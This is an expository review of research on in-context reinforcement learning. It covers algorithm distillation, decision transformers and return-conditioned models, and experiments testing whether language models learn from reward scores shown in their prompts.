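If a network is trained on too few tasks, its ability to learn from rewards does not extend to new ones. Laskin and colleagues tested this in a version of Dark Room where the agent has to find a hidden key and then a hidden door, with 6,561 possible combinations of key and door locations. Networks trained on 1, 9 or 18 combinations showed no learning on new ones. Those trained on 37 to 151 improved somewhat, and the best had trained on 1,212 or 2,424. Matching each new task to one from training would explain the failures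 with few tasks, but it would not easily explain how the best networks solved unseen combinations. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer also handled bandits whose payouts were noisier or less noisy than any in its training data.

These tests moved the reward to new places or made it less reliable, but a higher number was always better. A network that had learned only to return to the square where a 1 appeared would do well in Dark Room. This rule is a narrow form of learning from reward, and it would fail if the 1 marked a square to avoid.

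### Learning steps inside a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network's computation from input to output. If a forward pass can carry out the steps of a learning algorithm, the network could improve on a new task without a stored solution.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this is possible for temporal-difference learning, a standard method for estimating how much reward will follow a state. The method describes each state s by a list of numbers φ(s) and estimates its value as v(s) = w · φ(s), where w is another list of numbers. After a move from s to s′ with reward R, the update is:

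w ← w + α (R + γv(s′) − v(s)) φ(s)

The expression in brackets is a prediction error. An ordinary program stores w and changes it after each move. In the proof, the transformer instead receives a record of past moves and rewards, together with the state to be evaluated. Its layers run one after another, and each performs the equivalent of one update based on the whole record, so the estimate changes within the forward pass while the transformer's own weights stay fixed. For example, suppose a single state always leads to a reward of 1 and then the end of the episode. If the estimate starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5, one layer raises the estimate to 0.5, two raise it to 0.75, and 15 raise it above 0.999.

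Wang and colleagues also trained transformers on many randomly generated tasks, only to estimate values accurately. The resulting weights consistently carried out temporal-difference learning, although the same network could have used other methods. This is stronger evidence than a proof that suitable weights exist, but it covers a narrow case. The networks estimated values without choosing actions, and they used linear attention, a simplified form of attention. The theory of why training leads to these weights applies only to a single layer and does not guarantee that training will reach them.

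There is a similar construction for policy gradients, the family of methods to which REINFORCE belongs. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, consider a context of earlier outputs yᵢ with scores rᵢ. They choose the weights of a linear attention layer so that it changes the network's internal state h as follows:

h ← h + (η/N) Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ

N is the number of examples and η is the step size. The update moves the state towards each output in proportion to its score. Subtracting the average from scores of 1 and 0 gives 0.5 and −0.5, so the state moves towards the first output and away from the second. In a simplified model, this matches a REINFORCE update with the average score as its baseline.

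Standard attention behaves differently because its weightings are always positive. In Kaneko and Baldwin's version for standard attention, with a temperature of 1, scores of 1 and 0 give weightings of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the worse output still attracts the state, but less strongly. They describe their construction as an existence result and do not claim that trained networks use exactly these weights, although they also report experiments in which pretrained language models are shown scores.

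The two constructions show that a network with fixed weights can do more than recognise old tasks. They do not identify the procedure that the networks of Laskin, Duan or Lee and their colleagues use.

### Smaller training sets and longer memories

Algorithm distillation needs thousands of learning histories, and the ability to learn from context can appear late in training or fade again. Later work has concentrated on these problems. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) builds part of this ability into the transformer by adding a layer that finds earlier occurrences of the same short sequence in the context and makes the information there available. In Dark Room, such a layer can help the network find what happened the last time it was on the same square.

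This cut training data by a factor of up to 27 in the key-and-door task. It also made good training settings easier to find. In one Dark Room experiment, a random search took a little over 20 attempts, compared with more than 400 for ordinary algorithm distillation. But neither method generalised from only ten goals, so varied tasks were still needed even with the built-in layer.

Ordinary algorithm distillation discards the oldest steps when the context is full, along with any rewards they contained. Recurrent algorithm distillation, introduced by Ma and colleagues, instead uses a second transformer to compress the older steps into a small, fixed number of internal vectors. The network chooses its actions based on these vectors and the most recent steps. Whenever the recent part of the context fills up, the second transformer updates the vectors.

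Ma and colleagues used an interrupted bandit to test whether a reward can still affect a network's actions after it has left the context. The network pulled arms 50 times, went through a series of random actions with zero reward, then pulled arms on the same bandit 50 more times. Ordinary distillation with a short context lost the early results and had to explore again. A version with a long context handled 50 interrupting steps, the number used in training, but did much worse at 100 and 200. The recurrent version matched UCB at both longer delays. An input reward can therefore affect an action long after it has left the context, provided that the compressed memory preserves the information the network needs.

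In Dark Room, the recurrent version collected more reward than ordinary distillation and used about a fifth of the computation per action. The averages come from only three training runs, and Ma and colleagues name unstable training as a main limitation. They also list other recent methods that train networks to predict rewards or the values of actions as well as the actions themselves.

The recurrent version also did better than ordinary distillation in the key-and-door task, but two other methods collected more reward. One was the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which had learned from optimal actions, and the other was the In-Context Decision Transformer, which requires a desired return in its input.

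## What does a model do with a return it is told to achieve?

Algorithm distillation gives a network a record of past rewards. A return-conditioned model, such as the In-Context Decision Transformer, also needs a number for future reward. Because this number is in the input at every step, it can look like the model's goal.

### The decision transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer on recorded episodes from video games and simulated robots. It had no contact with the tasks themselves during training, an arrangement known as offline reinforcement learning. Each episode becomes a sequence of triples:

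(R̂₁, s₁, a₁), (R̂₂, s₂, a₂), (R̂₃, s₃, a₃), …

Here s is a state, a is an action and R̂ is the return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. The training program can calculate the return-to-go because the episode is already over. If the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 2, the returns-to-go are 3, 3, 2 and 2.

The network learns to predict each action from everything earlier in the sequence. For discrete actions, such as joystick moves, the loss is:

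L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(aₜ | R̂₁, s₁, a₁, …, R̂ₜ, sₜ, θ)

For continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. As in algorithm distillation, the loss doesn't favour high rewards. If an episode received no reward, the model is trained to predict that episode's poor actions when given a return-to-go of 0.

At test time the future rewards are unknown, so the operator enters a target return. Suppose the target is 3. The first action earns 0, so the input stays at 3. The second earns 1, so the program around the network subtracts 1 and the next input is 2. The third earns 0, so the input is 2 again. The network has received 3, 3, 2 and 2, the same numbers as in the recorded episode above, and it should act as the recorded agents did when they were about to earn 2 more. The past rewards can also be worked out from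 these numbers, since a drop from 3 to 2 means that an action earned 1.

One test shows the effect of giving the model a return as input. An agent passes through a room with a key, an empty room, and then a room with a door, where it gets a reward only if it picked up the key. Chen and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 episodes of random actions, which succeed about 3% of the time. When they requested success, the model succeeded in 94.6% of attempts. A network trained to copy the same episodes without the returns succeeded in 1.6%.

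Copying only the successful episodes worked just as well, at 95.1%. This suggests that requesting a high return just selects the part of the data that earned one. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained other networks to copy only the best 10% of their data. On a set of robot tasks, these networks scored 56.7 on average and the decision transformer scored 56.1. But in the Atari game Breakout, where data were scarce, they scored 28.5 and the decision transformer scored 267.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. The decision transformer's score varied a lot across its three training runs, but the gap is too large to ignore. The decision transformer apparently learned something from the poor episodes that it could use when asked for a high return.

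### Commands learned in hindsight

The idea is older than the decision transformer. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed a network that takes a desired reward and a time limit as inputs and produces actions, reversing the usual arrangement in which a network predicts rewards from actions. Schmidhuber calls these inputs commands, such as "get so much reward within so much time". A separate input gives the network the rewards it has obtained.

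The training examples come from hindsight. Whatever reward an agent earned between two moments, its actions are an example of successfully carrying out a command to earn exactly that much in that time. A trial of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such pairs of moments, so even a badly played trial supplies plenty of examples.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. With few enough states and actions, one could do it by counting:

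P(a | s, R, h) = N(s, R, h, a) / N(s, R, h)

The denominator is the number of recorded stretches that begin in state s, last h steps and earn a total of R, and the numerator is the number of those that begin with action a. In the toy example, one action earns 2 but leads to a state where the next step earns −1. Another action earns 1 and ends the episode. To earn 1 in one step, the model should therefore take the second action, and to earn 1 in two steps, it should take the first. In larger tasks, most combinations of state and command never occur in the data, so a neural network has to generalise from the ones that do.

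Their system also gathers its own data. It starts with random actions, keeps the episodes with the highest returns, trains on them, and then issues commands for returns slightly above their average. Reward therefore still affects the weights, because it determines which episodes remain in the training set.

Kumar, Peng and Levine published a similar method in the same year in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019). Chen and colleagues describe it as the closest forerunner of their decision transformer, and equivalent to one that receives only the current step. Their model scored much higher in Atari games when it received a longer history. In Pong, it scored 106.1 with 50 steps of context and 2.5 with one.

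Elsewhere the transformer may be unnecessary. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, found that a small feedforward network, which has no memory of earlier steps, did about as well as more elaborate methods on many offline tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, collected the published scores for nine simulated-robot tasks, which totalled 645.5 for the small network and 672.6 for the decision transformer. The small network did better on two maze tasks. So what these models do with the requested return doesn't depend on attention or a long context.

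### When a high return was luck

Suppose action A pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays nothing, while action B always pays 5. The average payment is 1 for A and 5 for B. The training data contain 1,000 episodes of each action, and the winning episodes occur exactly as often as expected. Applying Srivastava and colleagues' formula gives the following:

| Requested return | Recorded episodes with this return | Action chosen | Average return obtained |
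|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100, all with A | A | 1 |
| 5 | 1,000, all with B | B | 5 |
| 0 | 900, all with A | A | 1 |

An operator who asks for the highest return gets a fifth of what a smaller request would have brought. Asking for 10 produces the same action as asking for 0. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Yet according to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the usual practice is to set the input to the maximum reward.

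A is the right choice for anyone who needs exactly 10, since B can never return it. The mistake in this case lies with an operator who wanted a high average but asked for a high number. That mistake can't explain the poor result in a bandit that Wang, Yang and colleagues used as a test. In one version, the good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad arm does so with probability 0.1, but the player in the training data pulled the bad arm 90% of the time. In 1,000 pulls, the good arm then produces about 100 × 0.9 = 90 wins and the bad arm about 900 × 0.1 = 90 wins. A model that has learned the data perfectly and receives a request for 1 therefore pulls the arms equally often. It wins half the time, although it could win 90% of the time by always pulling the good arm.

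Bayes' rule shows where this goes wrong:

P(a | R) ∝ P(a) · P(R | a)

The best action for obtaining a return R is the one with the highest P(R | a), the probability that the action leads to that return. The model has learned P(a | R), the probability that the recorded player had taken the action, given that the return was R. This probability also depends on P(a), how often the player chose the action overall. In the experiment, the decision transformer settled on poor choices, as did a network trained to imitate only the better part of the data.

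*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which a model obtains roughly the return the operator requests. Actions must almost completely determine their results, which they don't in the gamble. The data must contain the requested return often enough from the same starting situations. The target must fall by each reward received, as it does in the decision transformer. The paper also gives an upper limit on the shortfall due to limited data, which *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) restates. This limit grows with the square of the episode's length and shrinks only with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

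One remedy is to change the labels. In *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), Paster, McIlraith and Ba sort the recorded episodes into groups that don't depend on chance events, and replace each episode's return with its group's average. In the gamble, all episodes with A, including the lucky ones, would get the label 1, and all episodes with B would get 5. A request for 5, now the highest label, would produce B. A request for 10 would no longer match any label in the data, and Wang, Yang and colleagues describe such unmatched requests as a weakness of relabelling.

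Their own remedy keeps the original returns but adds a critic, a second network that estimates an action's average return and the spread around it. During training, the critic's estimates push the model towards actions whose average return is at least as high as the target. Another loss term keeps the actions close to those in the data, since the critic may badly overestimate actions it hasn't been trained on. In the bandit, this model came close to the best possible result.

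A similar problem arises even in deterministic tasks. Suppose one recorded episode earns 5 on the way to a junction and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing before the junction and 5 after it. Combining the first half of one with the second half of the other would earn 10, but no recorded episode has a return-to-go of 10 at the start. A method that estimates values can find this combination by working backwards from the junction, but a return-conditioned model told to earn 10 has to extrapolate from episodes with other returns.

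### How close do models come to the requested return?

Chen and colleagues requested a wide range of returns and found that the model obtained higher returns when they requested higher ones in every task. In Pong and for two simulated robots, the obtained returns matched the requested ones almost perfectly. In the Atari game Seaquest, the model earned more than the best recorded episode when the requested return was high enough, so it had done more than look up episodes with matching labels.

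Later measurements showed a poorer match between requested and achieved returns. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, requested seven returns spread evenly over the range from the worst 5% to the best 5% of their data. They rescaled the results so that the lowest request was 0 and the highest 100. With one set of recordings from a four-legged robot, the decision transformer missed its target by 23.2 points on average and tended to earn more than requested. Its return-to-go should have reached zero at the end of the episode, but it fell in nearly a straight line to far below zero, whatever the initial request.

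Tanaka and colleagues looked for the cause in the network's attention. In the first layer, the position from which the network predicts its action attended mostly to states and very little to returns-to-go. Attention weights are only indirect evidence of what affects an action, but an intervention supported the explanation. The researchers rebuilt the network so that one part attends only to returns and another rescales the state and action representations by amounts computed from the return-to-go at the same step. The average error fell from 23.2 to 3.5 for the four-legged robot, and from about 19.5 to 10.8 over all twelve robot datasets.

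The repair worked poorly on some datasets. On recordings of a single mediocre policy controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the error fell only from 36.9 to 36.3. One policy tends to earn similar returns every time, so such recordings contain few examples of how to earn much more or much less, and changing the network cannot add any.

Yang and Zhang addressed the problem through the training objective. Their program changes the target by a random amount, the network predicts an action for both the original and the changed target, and a critic estimates the value of each action. If the higher target leads to the less valuable action, the loss includes a penalty. Over nine robot datasets, their typical error was 9.0 points, compared with 21.4 for the decision transformer and 18.6 for Tanaka and colleagues' rebuilt network, which still did better on two of the nine.

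The studies disagree sharply about HalfCheetah. With recordings from an agent that was still learning, Chen and colleagues reported an almost perfect match between requested and achieved returns, and Tanaka and colleagues measured an error of 7.2 for the decision transformer and 1.8 for their own model. Yang and Zhang found errors of 30.9 and 50.2 for the same two methods, and the requested return had almost no effect. Yang and Zhang's error measure gives more weight to large misses, which could account for part of the difference. The range of requests is probably more important, because a model can achieve requested returns that resemble its data without responding to other requests. Tanaka and colleagues stayed within the bulk of the recorded returns, while Yang and Zhang covered the benchmark's whole range, including returns that the recordings may hardly contain.

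Yang and Zhang's comparison also includes two methods, QT and QCS, that use a critic to push the network towards the actions with the highest estimated value. Both earned more than the decision transformer, with totals of 808.6 and 812.3 over nine tasks against 685.4, but they were much worse at matching the requested return, with average errors of 34.2 and 32.8. Training a model to earn more reward can therefore make it less responsive to the return requested in its input. A model can still do both well, since Yang and Zhang's own had the highest total, 856.9, and the smallest error.

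### Is the target a reward or an instruction?

Requests for low returns help to show whether a network values the reward or treats the requested number as an instruction. If it valued the reward, a smaller number would be no reason to earn less, but earning less is the correct response to an instruction. In HalfCheetah, the reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and Yang and Zhang's model runs fast when the target is high and moves slowly and cautiously when it is low. Tanaka and colleagues want to use this in video games, where a single model could provide weak opponents for beginners and strong ones for experts.

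Some models respond badly to requests for low returns. Srivastava and colleagues warn that their agent may not reliably follow such requests, because its training set keeps only the best episodes and drops the poor ones early on. The decision transformer tends to earn more than the operator requested, which is better explained by the target having little influence on its actions than by a desire for reward. Tanaka and colleagues found that the model's behavior changed little as its return-to-go fell, which fits this explanation.

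Another reason not to treat the target as a reward is that it goes down each time the agent earns something. If the model treated a high target as good in itself, earning a reward would count as a loss. The target is more like hunger, which declines as an animal eats, except that an animal that is no longer hungry just loses interest in food, whereas a model with a target of 0 should produce the actions that went with earning nothing in training. In the Dark Room task, this could mean staying off the goal square even when next to it.

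The initial target is also not an instrumental reinforcer in Rolls's sense, because it does not depend on an action. The operator enters it before the agent acts. Later targets do depend on the agent's actions, but only because the program subtracts the reward the agent has received from the previous target.

A defender of the goal interpretation could reply that a goal is whatever a system works for. Rolls himself defines a reward as anything an animal will work for. Given a target of 10, a good return-conditioned model acts in ways that usually bring 10, and it adjusts as the remaining amount changes. Instructions can also create goals. While someone is following an instruction to pick three apples, picking three apples is a goal of theirs.

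That last point is right, and it means that calling the target an instruction doesn't settle whether the model has a goal. The bandit is a more serious problem for the reply. A system that worked for a reward of 1 would pull the arm that gives that reward 90% of the time, but a return-conditioned model trained on those data pulls the bad arm as often as the good one. It reproduces the actions that came before the reward, whether or not they are a good way to get it. In a task without chance, those actions mostly are a good way to get it, so success there can't show whether the model is working for the reward or reproducing its data. The problem is smaller for models with a critic, because their training takes account of what an action brings on average. Rolls does not accept hard work as proof of a goal even in animals.

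The reply looks strongest where no operator sets the target. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network on dozens of Atari games, whose scores differ so much that no fixed target would suit them all. The network predicts how likely each return is in the current situation. The program then multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the return and draws a target from the reweighted distribution. The network predicts an action to go with that target.

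In the gamble, such a formula can lower the agent's average return by favoring high returns too strongly. The network correctly predicts returns of 0, 5 and 10 with probabilities 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. If the factors are 1, 10 and 100, the products are 0.45, 5 and 5. After rescaling, the program requests 10 about 48% of the time, 5 equally often and 0 about 4% of the time, so the agent chooses A in roughly 52% of cases. With factors of 1, 100 and 10,000, the program requests 10 about 91% of the time and the agent chooses A about as often, which lowers its average return to about 1.4.

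The preference also comes from the formula, not the network's weights. Without the formula, the same network would sample target returns as often as they occurred in the data, and the agent would play like the average of the recorded players. One can reasonably describe the network and the formula as a single system that favours high returns, but the part that favours them is a fixed rule that the designers wrote, and it would favour high numbers whatever they stood for.

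### Language models trained on text with quality tags

The same technique works with text. In *Quark* (2022), Lu, Welleck and colleagues generate text with a language model, score it with a reward function and sort it into groups from worst to best. They put a tag for the group in front of each text and train the model to predict the text that follows, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They then generate new texts using the best group's tag and repeat the cycle. They use this method to reduce toxic language, unwanted sentiment and repetition.

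*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied tags during the initial training on large amounts of text. An automatic scorer rates each segment, and the training program tags it as good or bad depending on whether the score passes a threshold. The model learns to predict both kinds of text, but at test time its input begins with the tag for good. This reduced undesirable output by as much as a factor of ten and largely preserved the model's other abilities. Deleting the bad text would have kept the model from learning anything else from it, much as copying only the best Breakout episodes kept a model from learning from the rest.

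Later systems allow finer control. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains a model on answers rated numerically for several qualities, such as helpfulness and humour, and lets the user choose the ratings for a new answer. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) marks harmful passages in the training text with a tag and then steers the model away from producing that tag.

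A quality tag is even less like a reinforcer than a return-to-go is. It stays the same however the answer turns out, and the model receives no later signal of whether the answer matched it. In training, the tag describes the text that follows, much like the label "poem" or "legal contract". The model learns which text goes with which rating, so it gives a humourless answer when a user requests one, just as it gives a funny one.

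## Do language models learn from scores written into their prompts?

A quality tag comes before the answer it describes. A score can also come after an answer, when a program adds both to the prompt for the next attempt. The prompt then resembles the history that a distilled network receives, but the experiments described here used general-purpose language models with no extra training on such histories, so any improvement from scores relies on abilities the models already had.

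### A prompt with scored attempts

Song and colleagues give a model the same task repeatedly, with its earlier answers and their scores in the prompt. One of their tasks is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷, using each number once, to make 24. The language model GPT-4.1 writes out its calculation in steps and lists the numbers left after each one. GPT-4.1 is also the evaluator. A separate prompt asks it whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, and it gives 3 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0 for "impossible". In a sample prompt for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model finds three earlier attempts with these rewards:

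| Attempt | First step | Second step | Third step | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 (reward 3) | 13 − 6 = 7 (reward 0) | 9 × 7 = 63 (reward 0) | 3 |
| 2 | 10 + 4 = 14 (reward 0) | 14 + 9 = 23 (reward 0) | 23 + 13 = 36 (reward 0) | 0 |
| 3 | 9 + 10 = 19 (reward 3) | 19 − 13 = 6 (reward 3) | 6 + 4 = 10 (reward 0) | 6 |

The prompt also includes an instruction, which on some rounds is to give an answer completely different from all the earlier ones and on others is to try for a higher reward.

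The third attempt shows how the rewards could help. Its first two steps earned full marks and left 4 and 6, but the model then added them. Keeping those steps and multiplying instead would give (9 + 10 − 13) × 4 = 24.

The model could answer correctly on its next attempt without using the scores. It might compute 4 × 6 = 24 without them, or try a different solution because the instruction asked for one. Experimenters can test whether the scores matter by removing or falsifying them while leaving the attempts unchanged.

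### Keeping only the successes

In early work, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested language models on multi-armed bandits (*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, 2024). Monea, Bosselut and colleagues describe those results as mostly negative, and add that the one prompting strategy that worked could not be extended beyond very simple tasks (*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, 2024).

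Monea and colleagues had more success with classification. In Banking77, one of their five datasets, the model reads a bank customer's query and has to name which of 77 intents it expresses, such as "declined transfer", without being given a list of them. After each guess, the prompt states in words whether it was right or wrong. Every query is new, so the model cannot succeed by repeating an earlier answer to the same question.

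The best method tested on this dataset raised the accuracy of the language model Qwen2.5-7B from 6.2% to 72.2% over 10,000 queries. The same model reached 86.2% when its prompt was filled with examples that people had labelled correctly. But when the program added every guess and its feedback to the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 17.4%, and the accuracy of another model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 17.2% to 10.4%.

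The successful method deletes all the wrong guesses. For each new query, it includes each remaining guess in the prompt with a probability of 0.1. Because the examples change each time, the model tries a wider range of answers.

Suppose the model has answered 100 queries, 30 of them correctly. The program deletes the other 70 guesses, leaving only queries with their correct intents to choose from. These are ordinary examples, like English words with their French translations, and a model that ignored the feedback could learn from them just as well. The program has used the reward to select the model's input, much as an experimenter does when training a network to copy only the best recorded episodes. Monea and colleagues acknowledge this, attributing the improvement to ordinary learning from examples combined with filtering and exploration, since the model first has to find the right answers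 by guessing.

Their comparisons make it possible to estimate how much the model gains from reading the feedback. These are the final accuracies of Llama 3.1 8B with random selection:

| Guesses available for the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 (150 intents) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Correct guesses only | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| All guesses, true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
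| All guesses, no feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All guesses, inverted feedback | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Wrong guesses only | 21.4% | 20.8% |

Adding true feedback to the unfiltered guesses raised accuracy by 15.0 percentage points on Banking77 and 19.4 on CLINC150. Neither condition filtered the guesses, so the model must have used the feedback itself. Deleting the wrong guesses added a further 20.2 and 23.2 points, somewhat more than the feedback had.

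Monea and colleagues call the gains without rewards, or with inverted ones, negligible, which is true when the program adds every guess to the prompt but not when it selects guesses at random. On Banking77, guesses without feedback produced more than a quarter of the gain that correct guesses did. A model can apparently learn something from the queries and its own guesses, perhaps which kinds of intent are likely.

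Making wrong guesses available alongside the correct ones lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 45.8%, even though the feedback identified them as wrong. In principle, a wrong guess is still slightly useful, because it rules out one of 77 intents for that query. Monea and colleagues suggest that models may be able to learn from mistakes only when they reason about them explicitly.

In a harder version of the task, the researchers replaced the names of the intents with meaningless numbered labels. Llama's accuracy on Banking77 rose from 2.0% to 45.4% when the prompt included only correct guesses, and did not improve at all without rewards. But again the program, rather than the model, used the rewards to choose the examples.

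Other researchers have also relied on the surrounding program for part of the learning. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), Chengrun Yang and colleagues used numerical scores to guide a model as it rewrote prompts. Song and colleagues consider this closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning, because it selects the highest-scoring items and filters out errors. Their own loop keeps failures in the prompt and leaves the model to interpret the scores.

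### Fifty attempts at the Game of 24

Song and colleagues' method solved 90% of 100 puzzles, with up to 50 attempts at each. It solved 84% when the model chose whether to explore or to aim for a higher reward. Best-of-N, which makes independent attempts and keeps the best, solved 49%. Two other methods use written feedback. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, solved 47%, and Reflexion, in which it writes down lessons from scored attempts, solved 44%.

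These percentages are running maximums, so a puzzle counts as solved if any attempt so far was correct. The success rate of individual attempts rose and fell as the instructions alternated.

With one attempt and no history, the model solved 6% of the puzzles. If every puzzle had a 6% chance of success on every attempt, 50 independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%, of them. The actual figure was 49%, which suggests that the model keeps making similar mistakes on many puzzles. Showing it the earlier attempts and asking for something different could therefore help, even without scores.

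Song and colleagues tested this by leaving out the rewards and always asking for a different answer, which worked significantly worse than their full method. Performance also dropped when they set every reward to 0, and when they kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. Always asking for a higher reward worked about as well as alternating the instructions, as long as the model received the real rewards.

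These controls suggest that the scores mattered, but neither isolates their effect. The run without rewards also lacked the request to aim for higher rewards. In the run with zeros, the scores were misleading as well as uninformative, since a nearly correct attempt got the same 0 as a very poor one. Random scores with the original instructions would have been a useful third control.

In the Game of 24, the model that was playing also produced the scores, so they contained no outside information. They could still help, because checking whether 4 and 6 can make 24 is easier than finding a full solution. Scores from outside can contain information that the model can't get any other way. To test whether a model could use such information, Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 scientific papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write their abstracts. They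 scored each attempt with ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version.

After 200 rounds, the model's abstracts scored 0.59. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, and Self-Refine and Reflexion reached 0.45 and 0.46. This is good evidence that the method does more than search through answers the model would have given anyway. It's weaker evidence that the model discovered what the papers contained, because the scores measure recall, which doesn't penalise extra words. A model could score higher by writing longer abstracts that mention more topics. That would still be a way of learning from the reward, but Song and colleagues report no run with false scores for this task, so it's uncertain how much the scores contributed.

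The method also did well on other tasks. In ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, its best return so far averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 83 for Self-Refine and 75 for best-of-N. In a writing task, an automatic judge preferred its final passages to Reflexion's best about 59% of the time. The advantage was less consistent on mathematics competitions. With scored attempts, Qwen3-32B solved 46.7% of the problems from one contest, compared with 43.3% with Self-Refine. When the model was allowed to reason at length before answering, Self-Refine did better, solving 83.3% compared with 80%.

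### True, flipped and random scores

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that was missing. They used ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The abstract mentions four benchmarks, but the experiments cover these three. For the programming problems, the reward was the proportion of tests that the model's program passed.

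In the main experiment, the language model Qwen-3.5-9B attempted each programming problem 50 times and each ScienceWorld task 10 times. After each attempt, the researchers' program stored the result for use in later prompts. For programming, it drew up to ten stored attempts at random for each new prompt. The researchers varied only the rewards in the prompt:

- True rewards were the actual scores.
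- Flipped rewards reversed the scale, so that a program that passed 90% of its tests had a score of 0.1 and one that passed 10% had a score of 0.9.
- Random rewards were drawn without regard to how good the attempt was.
- In the last condition, the prompt contained the attempts without any rewards.

Performance was better with earlier attempts in the prompt than without them, whether the attempts came with true, random, flipped or no rewards. Random rewards and no rewards gave almost the same results as true ones. Flipped rewards gave slightly worse results on the programming problems, but these were still well above the results with no earlier attempts. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern in ScienceWorld. A system that learned by repeating what scored well should have got worse when the scores were flipped.

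The experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit from true rewards. On HumanEval+, the model's programs passed 3.7 percentage points more tests with true rewards than with none, with a 95% confidence interval of −5.6 to 13.0 points. Kwon and colleagues argue that even a 13.0-point benefit would be small compared with the total improvement from seeing earlier attempts, but they do not claim that the effect is zero.

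The contents of the prompt could still differ between conditions, because the model produced its own history in each one. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every condition used the same five attempts per problem. They tested six models on 30 problems from each programming set, for a total of 360 problem-model pairs. In 213 pairs, a history with true rewards did no better than no history. In 133, it did better, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well. Only 14 pairs, or 3.9%, were "reward-sensitive", meaning that true rewards beat both no history and the two kinds of false reward.

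This last number is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the definition counts ties as evidence against the reward. If the rewards made no difference and there were no ties, true rewards would come first out of three in about a third of the 147 improved pairs, or around 49. The actual count is much lower, which suggests that ties were common, for instance because a model solved a problem every time whatever the rewards were. When Kwon and colleagues applied the same categories to the first experiment, about half of the improvements on MBPP+ were reward-sensitive.

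Kwon and colleagues damaged the stored programs to find out what the model gained from its earlier attempts when the rewards contributed so little. On MBPP+, the model averaged 0.245 with its own intact attempts in the prompt. It scored about the same when their middle lines were in the wrong order (0.243) and when each contained an added error that stopped it from running (0.242). With attempts at a different problem, the average fell to 0.122.

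Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model depends on the surface form of the attempts and their relevance to the task, not on their meaning. But a shuffled program still contains most of the names and operations a solution needs, so the model may have recovered some of the program's meaning. Relevance also mattered less in ScienceWorld, where the average was −42.2 with the model's own history and −43.0 with attempts at other tasks.

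### How a score affects copying

Even if a score has little influence on success, it might change how often the model repeats an attempt. Kwon and colleagues measured this by comparing the probability of an attempt τ when it is in the prompt with its probability when it has been left out:

Δ(τ) = log π(τ | q, M) − log π(τ | q, M without τ)

Here q is the problem and M is a set of ten attempts. The result is an average over τ's tokens, the short pieces of text a language model produces one at a time. A value of 0 would mean that showing the attempt made no difference.

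For the attempt with the lowest score, Δ was 0.416 when the prompt contained no rewards. Showing even this poor attempt thus made its tokens about e^0.416 ≈ 1.5 times as probable on average. Adding the attempt's true, low reward reduced Δ to 0.360, while adding a false, high reward raised it to 0.474. The best attempt also became more likely with its true reward and less likely with a false one, so the model responded to the scores in the expected direction.

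Kwon and colleagues put the effect of the reward at about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. This figure is the largest change from adding a reward, 0.474 − 0.416 = 0.058, divided by 0.416, the effect of showing the attempt without a reward. The difference between a low and a high reward on the same attempt is 0.474 − 0.360 = 0.114, or about 27% of 0.416. The reward matters more by this measure, but still much less than showing the attempt.

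The researchers also counted how often the model wrote the same program again, ignoring superficial differences. It reproduced the best attempt in 3.0% of cases with true rewards, 1.8% without rewards, and 1.6% when the best attempt had a false low score. Copying was about two-thirds more common with true rewards than without rewards. But 3.0% is still very low for a model that maximises its score, because copying the best attempt would guarantee the same score again.

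Low scores also did little to reduce repetition. When the prompt contained no history, 16.3% of the model's programs happened to match one of the ten stored attempts. When it included the attempts and their true rewards, 30.5% matched. Marking every attempt as a failure lowered the share to about 27%, and telling the model not to imitate repeated failures left it at about 30%.

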